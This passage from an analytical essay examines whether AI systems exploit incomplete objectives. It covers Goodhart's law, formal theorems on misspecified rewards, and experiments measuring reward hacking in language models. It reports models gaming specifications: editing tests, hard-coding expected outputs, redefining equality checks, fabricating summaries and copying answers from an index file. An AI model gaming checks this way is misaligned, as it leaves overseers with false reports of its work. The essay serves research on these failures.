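He is probably right about the essay, but the objection still deserves an answer. An ordinary person can judge most rescue plans a neighbour might suggest. But if a machine searches ten million plans for the one this person would rate most highly, some will be excellent and others will score well because the person has misunderstood them. The harder the machine searches, the more likely it is to find one of these misunderstandings. Step 4 applies to a language model whose answers serve as the score,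 just as it does to any other reward model. This is less worrying if the search is modest, or if the machine consults the model about each action instead of searching for whatever the model would like best.

A year later, Barnett admitted that he had been careless with his language and restated his point more simply. Around 2015, he wrote, many people working on AI safety expected designers to give a general machine a specific goal, which it would follow rigidly to its logical extreme. Language models usually don't behave like this, so step 3, taken literally, is a bad description of how they handle everyday requests. For example, a model asked for as many birthday party ideas as it can think of offers a sensible list and stops.

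Sceptics can still say that GPT-4 was only predicting what a decent person would say. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepted that the model's apparently ethical nature could conceivably be fake, but thought it more plausible that good behaviour had generalised naturally from training. He added that this did not show that machines smarter than people would be easy to align.

The five steps don't require knowing what GPT-4 was doing internally. The useful evidence comes from situations where the specification rewards something other than what the designers want. Asking a model an ethical question seldom creates such a situation, because developers train models to give answers that people approve of. A model that cared about people and one that merely produced whatever earned approval would give similar polite answers.

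### Why motivation might be harder than understanding

Defenders of the reply expect a machine's understanding to improve faster than its goals because the results of its actions correct its false beliefs. A machine with wrong ideas about chemistry will fail at chemistry, and the same faults of reasoning will probably show up in economics too, but a machine with the wrong goal may be superb at both. Training a machine to be good at many tasks therefore tends to improve its beliefs about everything, including human values, without giving it any particular reason to act on those values.

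Developers can push a machine towards the right goal by penalising bad behaviour in training, which is how they made language models as helpful as they are. But they can penalise only what they notice and recognise as bad. If a model writes code that passes every test but contains a subtle fault, the training may reward the fault.

There is also disagreement about how precise the goal has to be. If a machine is going to remake the world by itself, a small error in its values could matter enormously, and the complexity of human values makes an error more likely. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* proposes a more modest aim, which is to build systems that follow instructions in safe ways. Such a system mainly needs to reject options for "rogue behavior", and it can do that reliably without having exactly the right view of, say, how to weigh art against leisure. This seems right,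 and it leaves much more room for error in the system's values. But the system must still act on its understanding of what counts as rogue behavior, even when that behavior would earn a higher score.

### Goals in plain language

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini wrote that developers had already found a way to connect goals to understanding. They discussed language agents, which are programs that repeatedly call a language model to make plans, carry them out and revise them. Early examples included Auto-GPT and Voyager, which played the video game *Minecraft*. A language agent stores its goal as an ordinary sentence that people can read.

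They argued that language agents behave as though they had beliefs and desires, so people can predict them much as they predict one another. The argument does not depend on whether the beliefs and desires are genuine. In their view, language agents help with reward misspecification, goal misgeneralisation and the difficulty of seeing why a system acts as it does, which significantly reduces the probability that people will lose control of advanced machines.

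This is a serious objection to step 3. The delivery company that asked only for short delivery times got the fastest speed its vans could reach. If its owner instead writes "get the parcels there quickly" to a language agent, the agent can infer from what people usually mean by this that the owner doesn't want anyone run over. The owner doesn't have to list road safety, speed limits and the price of fuel. Even a short instruction can draw on a great deal of shared understanding, and some developers go further by giving their models written constitutions.

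However, developers also specify the agent's behavior by training its underlying model, often with rewards. The model's habits from training affect how it interprets the agent's written goal and what it does next. A flaw in those rewards will not appear in the written goal, which may be sensible. A commenter on Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's essay raised a related worry about attacks on the base model, and asked why discussions of language agents paid so little attention to its security.

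As a further safeguard, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggested that an agent act only if, for example, ten instances of the model all recommended the same plan. This would catch occasional random errors. But ten copies of one model are likely to share any fault that came from their training, so their agreement is worth much less than that of ten independent advisers.

### Acting against a known intention

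Researchers could test Premise C directly by asking a model whether the user would accept a certain shortcut, then giving a fresh copy of the same model a task in which the shortcut earns a higher score. If the model answers no and the copy takes the shortcut anyway, ignorance of the user's wishes is a poor explanation for the copy's behavior. The researchers would also have to make sure their instructions didn't seem to permit the shortcut.

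The summary that Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up in tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues comes close to this. The model almost certainly had some information about whether people want invented summaries. But it had read in the prompt that the check was loose, and it might have taken this as a hint that anything that passed would be acceptable.

Asking a model about its behaviour afterwards gives more direct evidence of what it can recognise. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has found that some models that used exploits acknowledge, when asked, that their users would not have wanted this. But the question itself may prompt the model to consider the user's wishes for the first time. A model can have the relevant knowledge without using it during a task.

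The distinction may not matter much to a user, since the invented summary is in the database either way, but it matters a good deal to a developer. If the model fails to use what it knows, a reminder in the prompt might be enough. If training has taught it to prefer the score, a reminder may have little effect, or may teach it to hide the behavior better.

### Which version of step 3 survives

The idea of a superintelligent machine that sincerely misunderstands a simple request is incoherent, as Loosemore and Hibbard argued, although Yudkowsky and his colleagues say that they never held it. Machines will still misunderstand people in smaller ways. A model may know what people generally want when they ask it to delete old files, but not know that one of the files is the only copy of somebody's thesis. And if Minsky was right that people often have no settled wishes until they face a choice,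 there will sometimes be no settled wish for the machine to know about. These faults should become less common as machines improve and ask more questions.

An intelligent machine is more likely to keep faults of motivation than faults of understanding, because knowing what its designers meant does not automatically change what it pursues. Step 3 therefore needs rewording: a machine pursues whatever its training and instructions have led it to pursue, and its knowledge of the designers' intent affects its behaviour only as far as they have led it to act on that knowledge. The reworded step is equivalent to the original for a plain reinforcement learner but weaker for a language model, because training has given the model a strong tendency to do what people mean. It is still unclear how well that tendency holds up when a score rewards something else.

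The reworded step allows for a machine that behaves better than the original argument predicted. It also allows for one that is more troublesome at step 5, since such a machine could hide its plans as Bostrom described.

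## What mathematical models show about incomplete objectives

An invented example shows how the same omission can be harmless at first and harmful later. The owner of a bottle factory has 100 units of capital. The factory spends *b* of them on bottles, keeps *s* as cash and leaves the rest idle. The owner values both bottles and cash, but each extra unit of either is worth less to him than the one before, so let the total value to him be ln(1 + *b*) + ln(1 + *s*). His only instruction to the machine that runs the factory is to raise *b*.

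| Stage | Bottles (*b*) | Cash (*s*) | Idle | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 30 | 40 | 6.87 |
| No idle capital left | 70 | 30 | 0 | 7.70 |
| Back to the starting value | 90.5 | 9.5 | 0 | 6.87 |
| No cash left | 100 | 0 | 0 | 4.62 |

The machine uses the idle capital first, which takes away nothing the owner cares about. After that it pays for bottles out of the cash, and once *b* passes about 90 the owner is worse off than when he started. The instruction was equally incomplete throughout, but the harm appeared only when the machine pursued it far enough. If the owner had tested a weaker machine that stopped at 70, he would have concluded that the instruction worked. Wiener's bottle factory ruined its owner in much the same way, though Wiener described it without mathematics.

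### When an omission becomes costly

*Consequences of Misaligned AI*, by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), gives general conditions for this pattern. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A robot's objective includes only J of them, where J is smaller than L. All the attributes draw on shared resources, so beyond some point the robot can't increase one without reducing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot keeps raising its score on this objective, which eventually approaches the highest score the resources allow.

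Their first theorem is that if the robot settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could give up a little of an omitted attribute and use the resources for something its objective includes, so it would not yet have settled.

This need not be bad for the person. Suppose the factory owner valued a unit of bottles at twice a unit of cash, however much he had of either. His value would be 2*b* + *s*, and spending the last 30 units of cash on bottles would raise it from 170 to 200. The omission would do no harm because every unit of cash the machine spent on bottles would leave him better off.

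The second theorem covers the cases where the omission does harm. It has two conditions:

1. If the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad for the person.
2. The floor of at least one omitted attribute is low enough.

Under these conditions, the robot will eventually push the person's value below any given level, whichever attributes she put in the objective and whatever optimisation method the robot uses. The theorem also shows that if the first condition fails, a robot can pursue some incomplete objective to the limit while repeatedly returning to an acceptable state.

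Diminishing returns are a common way to meet the first condition, and the logarithms in the factory example produce them. The second condition determines how far the owner's value can fall. The factory's cash cannot fall below zero, so his value cannot fall below 4.62. If the machine could also run up an overdraft of 0.99 units, his value would fall to about 0.02, and it would fall without limit as the overdraft approached one unit. The loss would be greater under the same instruction because the machine would have access to more of what the owner cares about.

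Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community, which is extremely hard to measure. They tell the system to optimise only revenue and engagement quality. Total value rises at first, then levels off and falls below where it began. The same eventually happens with any other pair of attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell chose the equations themselves, so these results are not measurements of a real website.

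Stuart Russell said that optimisation will often push omitted variables to extremes. In the theorem's model it always does, because every omitted attribute competes with the objective for resources. Real systems only partly meet this assumption, since some omitted variables, like the colour of the delivery vans, have no effect on the objective.

The other important assumption is that the robot optimises without end, whereas developers eventually stop training and most tasks finish. The theorem therefore shows which way a system with an incomplete objective will tend to move, but not whether a particular system will move far enough to do damage.

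### Changing the objective along the way

The same paper examines two possible solutions. One is to make the machine leave the omitted attributes unchanged. In the factory example, the cash would stay at 30, the machine would stop at *b* = 70, and the owner would be better off. But the machine must be told what to leave alone, and the problem arose because nobody had listed everything that matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that this would be hard to implement.

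The other remedy is for the person to check the results at regular intervals, and then change the objective or switch the robot off. This does not help if the robot can be wasteful. The factory's machine could have spent the cash before using the idle capital, which would have reduced the owner's value to 4.11 by the time *b* reached 60. If a robot might waste resources like this, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately.

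Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an "efficient" robot, which gives up an omitted attribute only when pursuing its objective requires the resources. The person can then include in the objective whatever she currently values most per unit of resource. Any gain in the objective will be a real gain, as long as the world stays close to its state when she chose.

For example, when the factory reaches *b* = 70 and *s* = 30, another unit of cash is worth about 0.032 to the owner and another unit of bottles about 0.014, so he should now tell the machine to raise cash. His value then climbs to its maximum of 7.86, when the factory has 50 units of each. If he doesn't check again, the machine will keep raising cash until the factory has 100 units of cash and no bottles, and his value will fall back to 4.62.

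This guarantee holds only if the robot changes the world slowly relative to how fast people can react and does not interfere with their ability to change its objective. The first requirement is a mathematical version of Wiener's warning about machines that act faster than their owners can correct them. A system that takes hundreds of actions between checks may not meet that requirement.

The model also makes mistakes easier to undo than they are in reality. In it, the robot can move from any state to any other that the resources allow, so the factory can turn bottles back into cash at full price. A real owner who noticed his mistake would still have a warehouse full of unwanted bottles.

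### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The factory shows one way a measure can diverge from what people want. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four such ways.

The mildest kind is *regressional* Goodhart. If a measure equals the true goal plus random error, choosing the highest scores also selects for lucky errors. Suppose ability and error both follow bell curves and vary equally. A candidate who scores four points above average will then typically be only two points better than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone, and calls this the easiest kind to beat because a statistician can discount the scores. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid it. Both claims are right, because discounting gives a more realistic estimate of the chosen candidate's ability but doesn't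 find a better candidate. Choosing higher scores still brings better candidates, so this kind cannot explain why more optimisation would do harm.

In *extremal* Goodhart, the measure tracks the goal under ordinary conditions, but optimisation pushes the system into extreme conditions where the relationship is different. For example, an instrument that measures wind speed well in a breeze may read too low in a storm that exceeds its design limits. *Embedded Agency* adds that this kind is harder to anticipate, because the change can be sharp. The bottle factory is another example, since making more bottles was good for the owner until the idle capital ran out.

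*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a language model can produce three answers to a question. Two of them each appear 49% of the time and have true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2% of the time and has an acceptability of 0.4. A flawed reward model scores the three answers 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. It ranks the two common answers correctly, so it looks useful, but it gives the highest score to the rare answer, which is the least acceptable.

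If a developer samples four answers and keeps the one with the highest score, average acceptability rises from 0.74 to 0.84. With 100 samples, the bad answer will usually be among them, and the average falls to 0.47. This is a small example of step 4, and it requires only drawing more samples.

*Causal* Goodhart happens when somebody acts on the measure without affecting the goal, or changes whatever connected the two. A teacher who alters test scores doesn't improve anyone's learning. Windmills placed using a model of wind speeds may themselves slow the wind. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) suggests that a reward model's preference for long answers could work this way. Informative answers may tend to be long, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative.

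In *adversarial* Goodhart, another agent with different goals exploits the measure. In the usual example, which may be untrue, the British in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

Only some adversarial cases depend on the machine's foresight. Regressional and extremal effects require only selection, as the three answers show. Causal effects require a machine that acts, but it can find the right action by accident, as Osei's robot did when it covered the dirt with a rug. Even cobra breeding could begin by chance, with someone who already owned a cobra. The machine has to predict what people will do only when it adapts its behaviour to their future checks, for example by behaving well until they stop looking. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not consider such strategies because the models it studied were too weak to use them,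 and it warned that its results might not hold for stronger models.

Most of the mathematical results in favour of step 4 therefore support the search reading of the argument, but they don't show that machines will outwit the people who check them.

### Proxies that can never mislead

Under the strict definition of Skalse and colleagues, a proxy is unhackable if it never ranks two policies in the wrong order. They proved that if a machine can use any policy, including policies that choose actions at random, the only unhackable proxies are those that score every policy the same, which makes them useless, and those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does.

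In the house with three equally dirty rooms, rewarding the robot for cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen was safe as long as each plan was certain either to clean a room or to leave it. The same reward can be unsafe when a plan only has some chance of cleaning a room. Suppose plan A always cleans the attic and nothing else, while plan B always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. The proxy scores are 1 for A and 0.9 for B, but the true values are 1 and 1.9, so the proxy ranks the worse plan higher.

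However, maximising this particular proxy would do no harm, because the robot would always clean both the attic and the bedroom, which is worth at least 2 and is better than either plan. The theorem shows that one possible policy can score higher on the proxy than another and still give a worse result. It does not show that training will end in a worse result. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict, and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition also counts policies that score badly on the proxy but would do great good, although they point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to stumble on a solution to climate change.

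The proof assumes that the machine can smoothly vary the probabilities of its actions, as modern neural networks usually can. The same result holds when the choice is limited to policies that score nearly as high as possible, or to policies that rarely act at random.

Skalse and colleagues also claimed that a useful unhackable proxy always exists if the machine must choose from a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this claim needs an extra condition, which excludes lists where the policies' patterns of behaviour all lie along a single line. With only two policies, a proxy that distinguishes between them either ranks them exactly as the true reward does or reverses the ranking, which makes it hackable.

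The same paper proves a similar impossibility for machines that plan with an imperfect model of the world, and in that case a finite list does not guarantee an exception. The result matters for the prediction reading because a machine that predicts the consequences of its actions relies on such a model.

*Correlated Proxies* counts a policy as hacking only if it does worse than some ordinary way of behaving, which makes hacking easier to rule out. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a proxy repaired with feedback is not hackable in this sense, a guarantee that a designer may reasonably settle for.

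### Rare but enormous errors

Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually add a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how much the trained model's output probabilities differ from the original model's. They hope that a model that stays close to its original behaviour will stay where the reward model is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this can fail if the reward model's errors have a "heavy tail", meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size increases.

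As an invented example, suppose that a reward model overrates one answer in a billion by 1,000 points. A policy that gives such an answer once in a thousand times, and otherwise behaves normally, gains about one point on average and moves only about 0.013 nats from the original model. If the reward model also overrates one answer in a billion billion by a million points, a policy that gives one of those answers once in a million times gains about the same but moves only about 0.00003 nats. Under a heavy tail like this, larger errors allow the same gain with a smaller move from the original model. If the tail were light, so that each extra point of error made an answer about 2.7 times rarer, either policy would move about one nat.

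With heavy-tailed errors, some policies have an extremely high average reward and remain very close to the original model, yet are no more useful than it was. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for policies that merely fail to improve, and Kwa and colleagues also say that training would not necessarily find them. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm, and proves that the tail of the error determines which applies. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies this distinction to the training of general-purpose AI, and explains that optimisation becomes harmful when the error's tail is heavy enough compared with that of the true goal.

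Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, partly by scoring tens of thousands of pieces of text. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one set was ambiguous. They then searched for text with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best example 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 in average reward, despite moving 13.35 nats from the original model. They could not search every possible text, and the reward models date from 2024 or earlier, so these results don't settle the question for current ones. Other kinds of reward may be more dangerous. For example, an agent that trades shares is rewarded with profits, and financial returns are known to have heavy tails.

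Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty raises true value without limit. But they think real errors probably are not independent. Suppose a reward model judges excellent and terrible answers perfectly, but makes large errors on mediocre ones, in both directions, that average out to zero. A search for extremely high scores will then mostly find mediocre answers that the model has overrated.

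This could explain why experiments have found over-optimisation even though the reward models tested look light-tailed. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes one such mechanism, in which strong optimisation pushes a model towards types of output that were scarce in the reward model's training data, and superficial features then dominate the score. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formal treatment that does not assume independence.

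### How much information an objective needs

Yudkowsky argued that no short wish is safe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) derives a similar result in a mathematical model. In the model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises its expected proxy reward will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical number of bits of information about the true reward. Without that much information in the proxy, people would do better with an agent that had no information about what they wanted.

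The paper also has a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designers can convey, some proxy improves on the present state of affairs if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The factory owner's crude instruction was a good one for a machine that could not get past *b* = 70. But the result doesn't show which proxy to use or where to set the limit, and designers facing competition may be tempted to exceed it.

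Both results concern agents that maximise a proxy. Language models usually don't do this when they handle everyday requests, so the first result applies little to them unless developers train them heavily to maximise a score.

### The comparison with incomplete contracts

Economists and lawyers were familiar with step 2 long before learning machines existed. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete but doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten. People leave gaps because they can't think of every circumstance, because drafting more clauses costs too much, or because no court could verify whether a condition had been met. Sometimes they leave a gap deliberately and expect to renegotiate when they know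 more. The paper concludes that faulty rewards are likewise "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

A stronger incentive can produce worse results. In an example from the economists Holmström and Milgrom, a school that pays teachers according to test scores will get more test preparation and less creative problem-solving. The school may do better to pay a fixed salary, even though test scores are easy to measure. Similarly, a designer might give a self-driving car a weaker reward for speed than is technically possible, so that it doesn't neglect cooperation with other drivers, which is harder to score.

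*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) adapts Holmström and Milgrom's model to AI. From five axioms, it proves that an optimised agent will put too little effort into any aspect of quality that its evaluation doesn't cover, whatever the training method. The proof relies mainly on the axioms that the agent's resources are finite, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, and that the optimisation is effective. It doesn't show that the neglect would be harmful. The paper also conjectures that beyond some level of capability, agents would start to degrade an evaluation rather than merely game it. That would greatly strengthen step 5, but the supporting analysis is only partial.

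Human agreements work even though they are incomplete, because other people and institutions fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example from Amodei and colleagues of a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. If somebody puts a vase in its path, the robot will knock the vase over, because the reward doesn't mention vases. For a human worker, the same contract contains an implied term about vases, and she will walk around it. She knows that a court or her employer could make her pay for breaking the vase, that she might lose her job or her reputation, and that she would feel bad.

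Adding a rule about vases would not solve the problem. If the boxes contained medical equipment that somebody needed urgently, nobody would mind a broken vase, unless the vase was sacred to the patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that any robust solution must let machines draw on society's norms, as people do, instead of giving them a fixed set of values.

The worker's behaviour depends on her being able to work out what the norms require and having reasons to comply. Since 2018, language models have become much better at working out what norms require. It is much less clear what would make a model comply, since it has no wages to lose and a court cannot fine it. Penalties in training may partly do this. The law can hold the owner responsible, but that gives the owner, not the machine, a reason to be careful.

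*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) applies similar ideas to agents that write software. These agents have broad knowledge from their training, but developers cannot assume that they will recover a project's unwritten requirements or apply them reliably. The agents also try out solutions far faster than people do, which leaves less time for anyone to add requirements missing from the objective.

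## Experiments that vary how capable the system is

The mathematical results do not settle the claim in step 4 that real systems exploit omissions more as they become more capable. In experiments, the answer depends a good deal on how a system is made more capable, because a larger network does not have the same effect as more training or more time to reason.

### Simulated traffic, epidemics and video games

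Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game *Riverraid*. Each flawed reward was a proxy for a true reward, which they also wrote down. They trained reinforcement learners on the proxies and compared the proxy and true scores as the learners became more capable. They mainly varied the size of the learner's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

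In one traffic task, self-driving cars had to join a highway from a ramp. The designers wanted short commutes, but they rewarded high average speed as a proxy. Smaller networks merged the cars, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks kept the cars stopped on the ramp. The cars on the highway, which were far more numerous, then did not have to slow down, so the average speed rose. But the cars stuck on the ramp made the average commute much longer.

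True reward fell for five of the nine proxies, so in those cases the better optimisers did worse, as expected from step 4. In four of the five, true reward fell abruptly at some network size, so somebody who had tested only smaller networks would have had little warning.

Greater capability could also help. One *Riverraid* proxy rewarded the plane for surviving longer and shooting less. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they earned more points in the game, which were the true reward. Pan and colleagues chose the proxies themselves, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real specifications fail.

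The epidemic result depends on what counts as harm, and some governments would have welcomed the larger network's policy. The proxy reward covered public health and the economy but left out political cost. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It scored lower on the true reward, which included political cost, because restrictions are unpopular when people can't yet see many infections.

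Pan and colleagues varied capability in other ways. More training on a *Riverraid* proxy first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Letting the cars control their acceleration more precisely lowered the true reward but left the proxy score about the same. Giving the epidemic planner more test results had a similar but smaller effect. These last two results are weaker support for step 4 than they seem, because the proxy score should have gone up if a better search had been exploiting the omission.

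Later experiments with language models differ on the effect of model size. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a threshold like the one in the traffic task. After training with a flawed evaluator, a model with 1.5 billion parameters hacked it 8% of the time, while models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three families did so 45% to 50% of the time. The larger models were also much better at working out what the evaluator would accept and how to exploit it. This is some evidence for the prediction reading of the argument, though the small model may have been too weak to carry out the exploit.

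*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that reward hacking became less common as models grew to 32 billion parameters, but the largest model still had a hacking rate of 11.9%, even with clean training data and an improved reward.

### Optimising against a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured the effect of optimisation itself in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

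One method was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model produces *n* answers and the developer keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The other was reinforcement learning. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The gold score then closely followed these formulas:

- best-of-*n* sampling: *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β ln *d*)

The constant α reflects how much the first bit of optimisation helps, and β reflects how quickly the benefit wears off. In both cases the gold score rises and then falls, as the factory owner's value did, while the proxy score keeps rising. The researchers chose the first formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

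Suppose, with invented figures, that α is 1 and β is 0.2. The gold score peaks when the developer chooses from about 1,400 answers and returns to its starting level only at about 200 billion, because the divergence grows with the logarithm of *n*. Doing serious harm through sampling would therefore take a great deal of computation, at least where this formula holds. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its starting point, although it also has to move the model further to gain the same benefit.

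Larger proxy reward models, and ones trained on more data, allowed the gold score to reach a higher peak. A language model with 6 billion parameters started with a better gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. The gold score also peaked at nearly the same divergence. Within this experiment, too much optimisation lowered the gold score, and the larger language model was no more prone to this. However, the comparison covered only two sizes, and both models were very weak by current standards.

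The gold model was a language model built on the same architecture as the proxies, so the experiment could not reveal mistakes they shared. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids this problem by using decision rules that a program can check exactly. In every replication, training with one flawed check produced lower true reward than training on the exact reward, and the difference was statistically significant in most.

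More recent work gives less reason to rely on larger reward models. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of answers in which one was good and the other was written to exploit the scoring. The models scored the good answer higher 68% to 84% of the time. On most types of exploit, the largest model did worse than some much smaller ones. The models also differed in design and training data, so this doesn't contradict OpenAI's result, but developers choosing between real reward models are also choosing between models that differ in all these ways.

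Further training has also caused harm with a newer kind of reward, in which a language model checks each answer against a list of criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) took the criteria on which answers began to earn credit during training and compared the checker's verdicts with those of a stronger panel. As training continued, the undeserved share of this new credit rose from 39% to 65% for medical questions and from 63% to 75% for science. The models were still improving, since the rest of the credit was deserved.

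### Reasoning models

Developers have recently made language models much more capable by training them with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The models learn to reason at length before they answer. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models in eight settings. Each pair had one model from before such training and one from after it. In one setting, a model answering customers' questions could send its feedback link only to friendly customers. In another, a sales agent could reach its quota by recording an invalid sale.

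Gaming increased in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170% relative to the earlier model. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. One would expect this pattern if models carry over habits from training, since much of the training involved code. But some of the earlier models made so little progress on the more complicated tasks that they had no chance to cheat, so part of the increase comes from greater ability.

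Comparing one model with itself avoids most of this difficulty. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran six models with low and high limits on reasoning, and all six gamed more at the high limit. The effect was small, and the error bars overlapped for three of the models. The two Claude models in the comparison gamed at least as often without reasoning as with it, so thinking for longer doesn't always make a model more likely to cheat.

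*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on longer tasks, such as searching server logs or speeding up a program. Each task had an honest solution but also allowed shortcuts. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to search a large log for certain records, which should have taken about eight steps. It found an index file containing the answers and copied them in two steps. Thaman scored correctness and exploitation separately, so this run counted as both correct and exploitative. The table shows some of the results.

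| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and their initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero exploited the tasks more than twenty times as often as V3 but solved only slightly more of them. Thaman rightly calls this only an association, because the models' later training differed in other ways too.

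Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of the tasks, but o3 took shortcuts in 11.8% of cases and Opus 4.5 in none, so capability alone cannot determine how much a model games its specification.

Thaman also presents Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as evidence that models with more emphasis on reasoning exploit more, treating the older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as the one with more emphasis. It is at least as natural to read the pair as a case of a newer, more capable model exploiting less.

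### Tests that no honest answer can pass

A model may be more likely to take a shortcut when it is unlikely to succeed by legitimate means. Bondarenko and colleagues (2025), of Palisade Research, had reasoning models play against a strong chess engine and reported specification gaming by OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1. This was an early warning about reasoning models, but Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that the study covered only one toy setting.

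Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, made many programming problems impossible to pass honestly. They had a language model alter the tests in two existing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, so that the tests contradicted the written task. For example, a function that should return 2 might have to return 3 to pass. The main instructions told models not to modify the tests or write code just to pass them, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any pass therefore meant that the model had broken the instructions.

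GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, passed 76% of the SWE-bench problems in which one test value was wrong, and 54% of those in which tests contradicted each other. On LiveCodeBench, where each problem involves one file instead of a whole project, it passed only 2.9% of the problems with one wrong value. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the value needed to pass it, or redefined "equal" so that every comparison succeeded.

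More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. The measure counts only successful cheating, so a weak model that tried to cheat and failed would get the same score as an honest one. This exaggerates any increase with capability, but it probably can't explain the whole increase, because editing a test takes little skill.

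The wording of the instructions sometimes mattered more than the choice of model. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose instruction and 1% under the strictest. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. Cheating under the loosest instruction was arguably obedience, because it told the models to pass all the tests, but both models still cheated more than 85% of the time under another version that left this out. On the larger SWE-bench problems, a stricter instruction only reduced GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%.

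Anthropic has used impossible coding problems to compare successive models. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of its results, Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 45% of the problems and Claude Mythos Preview hacked 37.5%. When the prompt told the models not to hack, the rates were 37.5% and 20%. The website All Things How reports that Claude Opus 4.7 also hacked 45% without that instruction, but only 12.5% with it. Compared with Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 was apparently better at obeying the instruction but no less likely to hack without it.

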